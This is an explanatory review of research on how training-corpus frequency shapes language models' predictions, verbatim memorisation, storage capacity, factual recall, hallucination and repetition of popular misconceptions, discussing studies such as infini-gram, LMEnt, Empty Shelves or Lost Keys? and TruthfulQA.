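Seven tokens is a short run, but longer runs are hard to count. A table of five-token runs in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would already take up 28 terabytes. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that instead stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, like the words beginning with "micro" in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last occurrences and calculates the count from the distance between them. This takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase.

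To predict a token, the program cuts tokens from the front of the preceding context until it reaches the longest ending that occurs in the corpus, which Nguyen denotes $\alpha$. It then uses the frequencies of the tokens that follow $\alpha$ there.

Liu and colleagues tried this on human writing from the Pile, a public corpus, after removing training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. The counts gave the actual next token more than half the probability in 47% of cases, against 29% for a five-token model. That share rose above 75% where at least fifteen tokens matched, though the median match was six tokens long. The counts were good for predicting the rest of a long word, stock phrase or name, such as "inity College" after "educated at Tr". They were poor for predicting the first token of a name, which requires knowing the fact itself, such as where the person was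 educated.

Text that people wrote follows corpus counts nearly half the time, and Liu and colleagues found that text from language models follows them to a similar degree. Much of language is predictable from the previous few words, whoever produces it. Agreement with counts therefore can't by itself be a sign of retrieval, unless we count human writing as retrieval too.

The counts also contain information that the models lack. Liu and colleagues mixed the two sets of probabilities and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. For GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, the mixture lowered perplexity on the Pile from 6.25 to 5.75. GPT-J had been trained on the Pile, so adding the counts would not have helped if its weights already held all of them. But the mixture did not generate better text. In early tests, the counts sometimes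 introduced an irrelevant token that disrupted the text after it.

### Do answers follow the counts of related phrases?

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict and have little to do with answering a question, so Antoniades, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared models with their corpora on particular tasks. They counted pairs of phrases because a question and its answer seldom form one continuous run in the corpus, where the relevant words may be sentences apart.

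They first took short phrases from the questions and short phrases from the answers. A separate neural network turned each phrase into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and they kept the pairs whose numbers were similar enough. For translation, one such pair is "new law" and "nueva ley". They then searched the corpus for documents that contain both phrases. The conditional frequency of an answer phrase $s^y$ given a question phrase $s^x$ is

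$$P(s^y \mid s^x) = \frac{C(s^x, s^y)}{C(s^x)}$$

where $C(s^x, s^y)$ counts how often the two occur in the same document and $C(s^x)$ counts the question phrase. If a question phrase occurs 2,000 times, and 500 times with the answer phrase, the conditional frequency is 0.25. Combining the pairs in an example gives a probability for the whole answer that depends only on the corpus.

Finally, Antoniades and colleagues rank the test examples by this probability, rank them again by the probability the model assigns, and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which they call distributional memorisation. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They mainly used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and were trained on the Pile, but also used OLMo, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on about 3 trillion tokens.

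| Task | Correlation with corpus counts | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| Exam questions that mostly need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| Exam questions that mostly need reasoning (MMLU) | Generally weaker | Correlation falls |
| Translation between European languages (WMT) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that the corpus lacks |
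| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Not significant | The rankings disagree more |

The figures for trivia and knowledge questions come from three-word phrases. One sentence of the paper gives the correlation above 0.35 for five-word phrases, but this looks like an error, because the direct comparison puts five-word phrases below 0.25. Infini-gram's long continuous runs also had correlations below 0.25. Answers to trivia questions thus follow loose associations between short phrases more than they follow long stretches of text. Even so, a correlation of 0.35 is modest and accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in the rankings.

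Antoniades and colleagues found that models translated much better into languages for which the corpus held more of the relevant phrase pairs, but the probabilities the models gave to particular translations did not follow the counts. Frequency seems to have affected how well a model learned to translate without determining which translation it chose. They suspect that skill carries over from one language to another.

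They take a low correlation as a sign of generalisation, meaning correct behavior on cases that the corpus doesn't contain. This is only indirect evidence, because a correlation can also be low when the counts are a poor measure of what the corpus contains, and the group concedes that its results depend heavily on how it filters the pairs. The evidence from mathematics is weaker still, because the Pythia and OLMo base models solved only about 3% of the problems, so they weren't generalising successfully. A model that guessed at random would also show a low correlation with the corpus counts. The translation result is more convincing, because the larger models did translate better.

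The trend with model size is also less settled than the table suggests. In the 2024 workshop version of their paper, Antoniades and colleagues fitted a straight line between the two sets of probabilities instead of comparing ranks. By that measure, the match for trivia fell as models grew, then recovered slightly. In the same version, corpus counts explained 42% of the variation in the OLMo base model's probabilities on MMLU and 51% after instruction tuning, even though the tuning data contained none of the relevant pairs. Instruction tuning apparently made the model rely more on what it had learned in pretraining.

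Finally, the group had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt's instructions in wording that was either common or rare in the corpus. OLMo answered 36.4% of trivia questions correctly with common wording and 29.8% with rare wording. This difference is worth taking seriously, and a gradient-based tracing of training documents also supported it. In mathematics, OLMo scored 3.1% with rare wording and 2.5% with common wording, but that difference amounts to a few problems and is too small to mean much.

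### Copying word for word

Correlations measure a loose kind of dependence on the corpus. Verbatim memorisation, in which a model reproduces a passage exactly, is the other extreme. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) surveys research on it. Researchers usually define a passage as memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it. They most often test this by giving the model 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50.

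Estimates of how much text models copy depend on the method used. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with snippets of web text and checked suspected copies by hand with Google searches, confirming copies of about 0.00001% of the training data. Nasr and colleagues later automated the check for several open models, using millions of five-token prompts from Wikipedia, and found that between 0.1% and 1% of the models' output was memorised text. Counting near-copies, which differ from the source in a spelling or a comma, can double the total.

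Models copy more training text when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often in the corpus and when the prompt is longer. Satvaty and colleagues report the same pattern for linked details such as a name and a phone number, even when the model rewords the sentence around them. Repetition increases copying because each occurrence of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction. A larger network can store more text, and a longer prompt narrows down the passages it could have come from. Copying is the clearest case of frequency-based retrieval in the literature, but it accounts for a small share of output.

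A model can reproduce text from its training data without having memorized it. For example, a model told to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times may well produce a string that is in its corpus, but it only needs to follow the instruction. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on deduplicated web text. When the training set was tiny, the models could complete every passage in it. As the set grew, the success rate fell until it matched the rate for passages the models had never trained on, and the passages they could still complete were predictable text. Ordinary corpora contain duplicates, so this doesn't show that large models never copy. It does mean that exact matches need to be compared with how often a model would produce such passages without having trained on them.

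### How much of the output is new?

Another approach is to count the n-grams in a model's output that are absent from its training corpus. The studies that have done this disagree about the effect of model size. According to Antoniades and colleagues, Merrill and colleagues found in 2024 that models produce fewer new long n-grams than human writers do, and that larger models produce fewer than smaller ones. In translation, Antoniades and colleagues found that larger models produced more new phrase pairs.

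Their explanation is that the prompts differed. Merrill and colleagues used text from the Pile's validation set, which resembles the training data and so makes familiar continuations more likely. Translation exercises resemble the corpus much less. This explanation is plausible and fits the infini-gram results, in which larger models given prompts from the Pile produced text with slightly longer matches in the corpus.

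The studies also counted different things. A phrase pair is new if its English half and its Spanish half never occur in the same document, even when each half is common. A pair counts only if its halves are close in meaning, so a model that translates badly produces few pairs, new or not. For example, given an English sentence about a vote in the American House of Representatives, a Pythia model with 410 million weights wrote fluent Spanish about a proposal from a regional development commission, which the English never mentions. A larger model that translates the sentence correctly will produce more matching pairs, and so probably more new ones, whether or not it depends less on its corpus.

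How closely outputs match the corpus also depends on how tokens are picked. Liu and colleagues found that greedy decoding gave longer matches with the corpus than human writing has, while more random sampling gave shorter ones. The share of new n-grams can therefore change without any change in the weights, so it is not a direct measure of how original a model is.

### How much the weights can hold

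Another approach is to measure how much of its corpus a model could store. Morris and colleagues did this with sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since $\log_2 2048 = 11$, specifying a sequence takes $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. After training, the group computed how many bits someone with access to the model would still need, and subtracted that from 704 to find how many the model had stored.

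The number of bits a model stored rose with the number of training sequences, then stopped at a ceiling that depended on the model's size. A model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across sizes, the ceiling was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight. The 2026 version of *How much can language models memorize?* keeps the estimate of 3.6.

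For a model with 8 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens, the sum is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits} \approx 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}$$

$$\frac{2.9 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits}}{1.5 \times 10^{13} \text{ tokens}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits per token}$$

For comparison, Llama-2 70B had a perplexity of 4.59 on the Pile, so encoding each token takes about 2.2 bits even with the help of that model's predictions. The 8-billion-weight model has room for only about a thousandth of that. Llama 3.1 405B, with a corpus of similar size, has room for about 0.1 bits per token, roughly twenty times too little, so neither model can store its whole corpus.

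The estimate involves some extrapolation, since the models that memorised random sequences had at most 20 million weights. It is also a lower bound, because a better training method might store more. But for the models to be able to store a complete copy of the training data, the estimate would have to be about twenty times too low for Llama 3.1 405B and about a thousand times too low for the 8-billion-weight model.

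The model could still store a large amount of text from the corpus. At 2.2 bits per token, 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 13 billion tokens, or just under a thousandth of the corpus, if it stored nothing else. The passages that occur most often are the most likely to be stored. An approximate retriever in Kambhampati's sense doesn't need a complete copy.

On real text, Morris and colleagues found that models stored individual passages until they were full. Given more data than they could hold, the models stored less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better. One theory is that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages. Morris and colleagues also tested whether one can tell from a model's loss that a given passage was in its training set. They derived a formula for how well this test works and checked it on models of up to 1.5 billion weights.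 It implies that for modern models the test does no better than chance on an average passage, which suggests that these models keep almost nothing specific to a typical page.

### Word frequencies and popularity

Single-word frequencies take very little space, and models plainly do pick them up. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, asked how much of a model's test score they can account for. Their measure is the cross-entropy from pretraining, applied to single words:

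$$-\sum_w Q(w) \log P(w)$$

Here $Q(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$ in the test and $P(w)$ is its frequency in the corpus. The value is low when words that are common in the test are also common in the corpus.

The group trained models of three sizes from scratch on four public corpora and gave them ten tests. On every test, models did better when the words in their corpus more closely matched those in the test. Models trained on C4, an older collection of web pages, even beat those trained on two newer and supposedly better corpora on the tests whose vocabulary C4 matched best.

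Corpora differ in many ways besides vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also varied the match within a single corpus. They ranked documents by fit to the words of seven tests, kept between 20% and 80% of them, and trained a new model on the same number of tokens each time. In one corpus, accuracy on the seven tests rose at a rate of about 14 percentage points per bit of improvement in the match, but the match changed by only a fraction of a bit, and the largest gain was about four points. Accuracy on four other tests showed no such trend. Most of the gain on the seven tests remained when they removed documents that overlapped with the test questions.

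This is good evidence that the choice of documents matters, but it doesn't isolate word frequency. A document that uses the vocabulary of a science quiz probably also states the relevant facts, so selecting documents by their words will make those facts more frequent too. The tests also favor an effect of word frequency, because they score a model by which of several answers it assigns the highest probability as text. The measure failed to predict how the corpora ranked on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

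*Lexical Popularity* (Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli, 2026) examines individual test questions rather than whole tests. Kim and colleagues cite its finding that models tend to do better on questions whose words are more common in pretraining data. This is a correlation, and questions with more common words may also just be easier.

Frequency has a more direct effect when the question is about how well known something is. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured models' exposure to 2,000 entities (people, places, organisations, works of art and products) in a fully public corpus. Models then rated each entity's popularity or chose the more popular of two. Their judgments followed exposure in the corpus more closely than they followed Wikipedia page views, especially when the models had to choose between two entities.

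We should expect a close match here, since a model trained only on text has little other evidence of popularity. The study also found a strong correlation between page views and exposure in the corpus. This makes page views a reasonable but imperfect substitute for frequency in research on factual recall, which often relies on them when the corpus is private.

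## Recall of facts: what frequency decides and what it does not

A model has to learn facts like a stranger's birthday or the year a museum opened from its training data, because it can't calculate them. Frequency should therefore matter more for recalling them than for almost anything else, and early studies found that it does. Newer work separates whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can produce that fact when asked, which the early studies measured together.

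### The early evidence

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of trivia questions and, for each one, counted the documents in a model's training corpus that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

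How often the subject and answer of a question appeared together mattered more than how often either appeared on its own. When they appeared together in fewer than five documents, the frequency of either one no longer predicted accuracy. A million mentions of Florence in the training data do not help a model recall that an obscure poet was born there. The count is rough, though. In a sample of 300 documents that the group read, a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

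To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so badly worded or confusing questions are unlikely to explain models' lower accuracy on rare facts.

They also trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that used to have many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. So the relevant documents do cause the correct answers. But deleting all of them doesn't show how much a model gains when a fact goes from 100 documents to 1,000, and the second model also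 trained for 30% fewer steps.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 14,000 questions about entities from the famous to the obscure, measuring popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of corpus counts. Larger models did better mainly on questions about popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, a model with 6 billion weights scored about 15% and a far larger version of GPT-3 scored only 19%. For some kinds of question, accuracy showed no trend with popularity, because a model can often guess, for example, a person's country from the name. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found the same decline in accuracy from well-known to obscure entities in GPT-4 and Llama 2, but no consistent decline from common kinds of relation to rare ones.

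Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend line for rare facts and concluded that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights to match people. The extrapolation spans nearly seven orders of magnitude, so the estimate deserves little trust.

Better counts have since confirmed the main result. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion weights on a copy of Wikipedia in which software had labelled the mentions of each entity, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than page views did. Frequency still didn't fully determine which facts the largest model knew. As training went on, it learned some facts that had appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. For the most frequent facts, correct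 answers were associated with passages that named both entities outright instead of using a pronoun or nickname.

Frequent facts were also harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues put false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and asked the model to complete the same sentence. The model repeated the false answer less often when the subject and the true answer had appeared together often in training.

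### Size and frequency in one formula

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in a single law. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32. A program scored each of the 8,913 references the models returned by comparing its title, authors, year, journal and identifier with real records. This score was multiplied by a relevance score to give a quality between 0 and 1. One member of the group co-founded the company that makes the program, so the other four compared its results with those of human raters. The program agreed with the raters 94% of the time and never accepted an invented reference.

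For 16 models from four families, the best fit was

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $P$ is the number of weights in billions, and $S$ is the number of catalogued works on the topic, a proxy for the topic's frequency in the corpus. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

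Take a model with 70 billion weights and the topic of climate change, with about 1.2 million works. The logarithms are 1.845 and 6.087, so the sum is

$$1.48 \times 1.845 + 0.46 \times 6.087 - 5.19 \approx 0.34$$

and $\sigma(0.34)$ is about 0.58. For the rural dropout topic, the sum falls to −1.77 and the predicted quality to 0.15. The same sum for other cases gives these predictions:

| Weights | Rural school dropout (32 works) | Voter turnout (10,283 works) | Climate change (1.2 million works) |
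|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

By this formula, doubling the number of weights improves recall as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by nine. That probably understates the effect of frequency, because a new paper on a topic mostly adds new facts rather than repeating old ones.

Size alone explains 42% of the variation in the scores, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Smith and colleagues also report 74% to 94% within single model families, but those fits relate each model's average score to its size alone, with three to six models per family. Averaging over topics removes much of the scatter, and size explains 79% of the variation in average scores across all 16 models. Training also matters, since two Llama models, each with 70 billion weights, averaged 0.61 and 0.45.

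The group motivates the curve with a picture of signal and noise. In this picture, more frequent facts leave stronger traces, larger networks have less interference between traces, and recall succeeds when a trace stands out from the interference. The group says the formula is consistent with this picture but not derived from it.

When two of the small models had no reference to recall, they made one up from whatever was common in that kind of text. The smallest Llama model offered nine references on political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. A small Qwen model cited an author called Smith in all 24 topics. Larger models correctly recalled less-cited works. The correct references from the 8-billion-weight Llama had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

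The topic effect is imperfect evidence about frequency, because a broad topic would be easier even if the corpus mentioned every paper equally often. A model asked about education can choose its ten most familiar papers from nearly six million, while a model asked about rural dropouts has very few to choose from. The citation counts are better evidence because they concern single papers, but they too show only a correlation. Smith and colleagues had no access to any model's corpus and say that only controlled training could show causation.

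The largest model they tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion weights), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropouts. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. Calculating from their rounded coefficients gives 33 trillion, so such projections are rough.

### The floor set by facts seen once

Some errors come from gaps in the corpus, and adding weights can't fix them. Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which ties a base model's errors to the share of facts seen only once, starts from a statistical method called Good–Turing estimation. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. Then the chance that the next such statement from the same source concerns somebody new is about 20%. The once-seen facts matter because they indicate how many facts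 the corpus lacks. A model can remember all the once-seen birthdays and still be subject to the theorem's lower bound on errors.

To get from missing facts to errors, Kalai and colleagues use an easier task, which is to tell true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of birthday statements, half of them true and half with a random wrong date, where a fifth of each half concerns people the corpus never mentions. The model acts as the judge by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a set probability. It has no basis for judging the unknown people. If it rejects all of those statements, it wrongly rejects a fifth of the true half, which is 10% of the pile. If it accepts them all, it wrongly accepts a fifth of the false half, again 10%. The theorem links this to the model's own output:

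$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times (\text{misjudged share}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which should be small in a base model. Ignoring $\delta$, doubling the 10% and subtracting 0.3 percentage points gives a lower bound of 19.7%.

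A model that always replied "I don't know" would fall below the bound, but it would predict its training corpus very badly. The bound therefore applies to base models. Later training can get below it by teaching a model to decline to answer, though this doesn't always work. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

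The floor is much lower for material that many texts repeat. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, reasoned that few article titles appear only once, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent them. Yet the models that Smith and colleagues tested invented many. The checking program could not verify any part of 42% of the references from the 8-billion-weight Llama. These errors need another explanation. Either the weights don't hold the fact, or they do and the model fails to produce it.

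### Stored facts that don't come out

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to tell these two explanations apart. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, used a language model to help write ten questions about each, and asked 13 models the questions. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The test for encoding recreates the conditions of pretraining. The model receives the article's text up to just before the answer, typically about 100 words, and has to complete the sentence. In a second version, a question replaces the last sentence. Each model gets eight attempts at each version, with no written reasoning, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the attempts at either version are right.

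The test for recall takes the passage away. Two questions ask for the club given the band, in different wordings, and two ask for the band given the club. The model counts as knowing the fact only if it gets most of its attempts right on all four. Running the recall test with and without written reasoning sorts the facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Completes the fact in its source context | Answers all four questions directly | Answers all four after written reasoning |
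|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since replaced, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without writing out their reasoning. In Google's open Gemma 3 family, larger models stored many more facts, but their recall didn't improve as much. Going from 1 billion to 27 billion weights cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

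Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with those from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Frequency affected recall more than encoding, with gaps of about 21 and 5 percentage points.

Large models seem to have many of the answers to obscure questions in their weights, even when they fail to give them. In 2022, most researchers took such failures to mean that the models had never stored the answers. That is still largely right for small models, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights had a much wider encoding gap than the large models.

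### Is completing the source sentence a fair test?

These results depend on the assumption that a model has stored a fact if it can finish the sentence the fact came from. But a model might partly infer the answer from context, since a hundred words about a band's early days narrow down the possible venues. Calderon and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding facts that seemed guessable and by switching off written reasoning. A cleaner check would be to run the same test on articles written after a model's training ended, where any success would have to be guesswork.

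A model could also pass the test by memorising the passage. It would then have the words in its weights, but perhaps in a form it can recall only when given the original lead-in. Calderon and colleagues would still call that encoding, which is reasonable because their definition requires only that the information be present. This is a limited kind of knowledge, and it fits the approximate-retrieval account well. But the researchers found no significant difference between questions that stuck closely to Wikipedia's wording and questions in more natural language, so recalling a fact doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording of the question.

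A bigger problem is that the two tests have different pass marks. Encoding requires one success out of two tasks, while recall requires four out of four. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of passing any single task on a popular fact and 80% on a rare one, that the tasks are independent, and that encoding and recall are equally difficult. The model would count as encoding 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, a gap of 3 points. It would count as recalling 66% and 41%, a gap of 25 points. These hypothetical results are similar to the real ones, even though the example includes no difference between storage and access.

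Real tests on the same fact are far from independent, so this arithmetic overstates the effect. But some of the contrast between a small encoding gap and a large recall gap must come from the scoring. Narrower comparisons give stronger evidence of a real difference. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 still missed 17% of the facts it had encoded.

### The reversal curse

GPT-5 recalled 74% of encoded facts when asked reverse questions, compared with 83% when asked direct ones. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. Researchers call this gap the reversal curse, after a finding by Berglund and colleagues that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A".

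The reversal curse is hard to explain by co-occurrence alone. Oasis and the Boardwalk co-occur equally often whichever one a question asks for. But recall depends on how often the answer follows the cue, because next-token training isn't symmetrical. A sentence that mentions the band and then the club trains the model to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club.

When Calderon and colleagues turned the questions into multiple choice, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. They were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions but have difficulty using it in reverse.

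A correct answer to a multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk shows that the model can check a candidate, but not necessarily that it has a link from the club to the band. "Oasis" is among the options, so the model can start there and use the forward link it learned in training. Similarly, a person who can't think of an actor's name may recognise it at once in a list.

### What written reasoning recovers

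Models recalled many more facts when they could reason in writing before answering. Doing so let models built for reasoning correctly answer 40% to 65% of questions about facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% for facts they had not encoded. The gains were larger where direct recall was weaker. Reasoning added 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between them.

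These questions need no chain of deduction, so it isn't obvious why writing out reasoning should help. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the models more consistent, so they ruled out the possibility that it merely produces more varied answers, some of which happen to be right. They think the extra text helps a model recall a fact it already holds. For reverse questions, this could happen if the model writes down the names of a few bands, since each name becomes a cue for the forward link.

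The dependence on encoding is the study's best evidence that the encoding test measures something real. It isn't conclusive, because a fact that a model can complete in context is probably easier in other ways too.

Reasoning helps much less when the request is open-ended. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models in September and October 2026 to list everything they knew about 500 randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, and compared the lists with facts gathered from Wikipedia and the web. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.6, more reasoning raised the share of reference facts it produced from 17% to 31%, as the number of facts it listed per subject rose from 11 to 23. Reasoning may help less with open requests because they give a model no particular fact to look for. Also, Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning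 with no reasoning, while Giordano and Razniewski compared low, medium and high settings.

No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts, but this is a poor measure of how much the models have stored. The reference collection had about 110 facts per subject, while the models were told in the prompt that five or ten could be enough for a less popular subject. In a separate test of facts about people, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 out of 100. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that this reflects trained caution, so the empty lists are weak evidence that the model lacks facts about those people.

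### How much knowledge fits in the weights

A model still can't recall what it has no room for. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight on random text. For facts, the usual figure is about 2 bits per weight, from experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on invented facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, explains what a fact costs. A founding year could plausibly be any of about 500 years, and since $\log_2 500 \approx 9$, storing it takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could hold

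$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 2}{9} \approx 1.8 \text{ billion}$$

founding years, if it learned perfectly and stored nothing else.

Real models fall far short of this because they also have to store grammar, vocabulary and skills, and because a model usually needs to see a fact many times before learning it. Li cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data. Capacity limits how many facts a model can hold, and repetition strongly influences which ones it learns.

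### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

If storing facts takes weights, the number of obscure facts a model knows should indicate how large it is. Li built a test on this idea, mainly to estimate the sizes of commercial models, which their makers keep secret. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of a little-known institution, or for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Across 93 open models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of weights, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores.

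Some of that fit comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them into tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, and dropped about 15% because a smaller model succeeded where a larger one failed. This favours questions on which size helps. However, the same broad pattern appears in tests without this filter. Smith and colleagues found that recall rises with the logarithm of model size, and Giordano and Razniewski found the same for ten open models.

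The estimates for commercial models are much less reliable. The first version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights, a number that spread widely online. Two researchers re-ran the analysis in a LessWrong post, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that the scoring deducted points for wrong answers but reset any negative tier score to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and made the line relating score to size too flat, so a high score implied an enormous model. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

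Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that "no single point estimate is honest". The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 ambiguous questions and gives a range for each model. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, which is too wide to be very useful as a measurement.

The scores are still useful because the questions cover far more obscure facts than those of Calderon and colleagues. GPT-5 answered 44% of questions correctly in the second-hardest tier. In the hardest tier, made up of questions that none of the reference models could answer, the best models scored 22% to 28%, which Li attributes partly to lucky guesses. The finding that large models encode nearly everything therefore holds for facts from Wikipedia articles, which are prominent by the standards of the web, but models may well lack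 more obscure facts.

Written reasoning follows the same pattern. It raised scores by only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models. The benefit was largest in the middle tiers and disappeared in the hardest. This is what we would expect if reasoning helps a model find stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

Li's most robust result is that models of a given size have shown no statistically significant improvement over time in recalling obscure facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month. Other researchers have estimated that the number of weights a model needs for a given level of ability halves about every three and a half months. If that applied to obscure facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The LessWrong critics tested the first version of Li's result in several ways,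 including controls for the company and model family, and it held every time.

Over the same years, models of a given size improved greatly at mathematics and programming. Li attributes this to better training, which can fit a skill into fewer weights because one procedure covers many cases. Li argues that an arbitrary fact, such as a founding year, always needs the same amount of storage because it can't be derived from anything else. If Li is right, a model's arbitrary facts and its skills depend on the training data in different ways, and the strong frequency effects in factual recall are a poor guide to how the same model does arithmetic.

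## Common beliefs and errors: when a model gives the popular answer

Obscure facts are hard for a model because few texts contain them. Common misconceptions pose a different problem, because plenty of texts cover the subject but many are wrong. A large web corpus will contain both the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis and the correction. If a model has learned both and still gives the popular answer, its output depends on more than what it has stored.

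### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat popular errors. Its 817 questions cover health, law, finance, politics and other subjects, and were written so that some people would answer them wrongly because of a false belief. The standard of truth was strict, so the claim that Libras have friendly personalities counted as false.

Lin and colleagues tested for what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that are likely given the model's training data. These differ from ordinary failures of learning, such as when GPT-3 was asked for 1241 × 123 and answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. A model that predicts its training data better should make fewer mistakes like that one, but it should repeat popular errors more often because it more accurately reproduces what people write. Larger models should therefore do worse on the test,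 and they did. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

The best model, GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But an answer counted as truthful if it avoided false statements, so "No comment" passed, and a small model could score well by saying little. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Models can't improve their scores by saying little in the multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities they give to true and false answers. Larger models did worse on that version too, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

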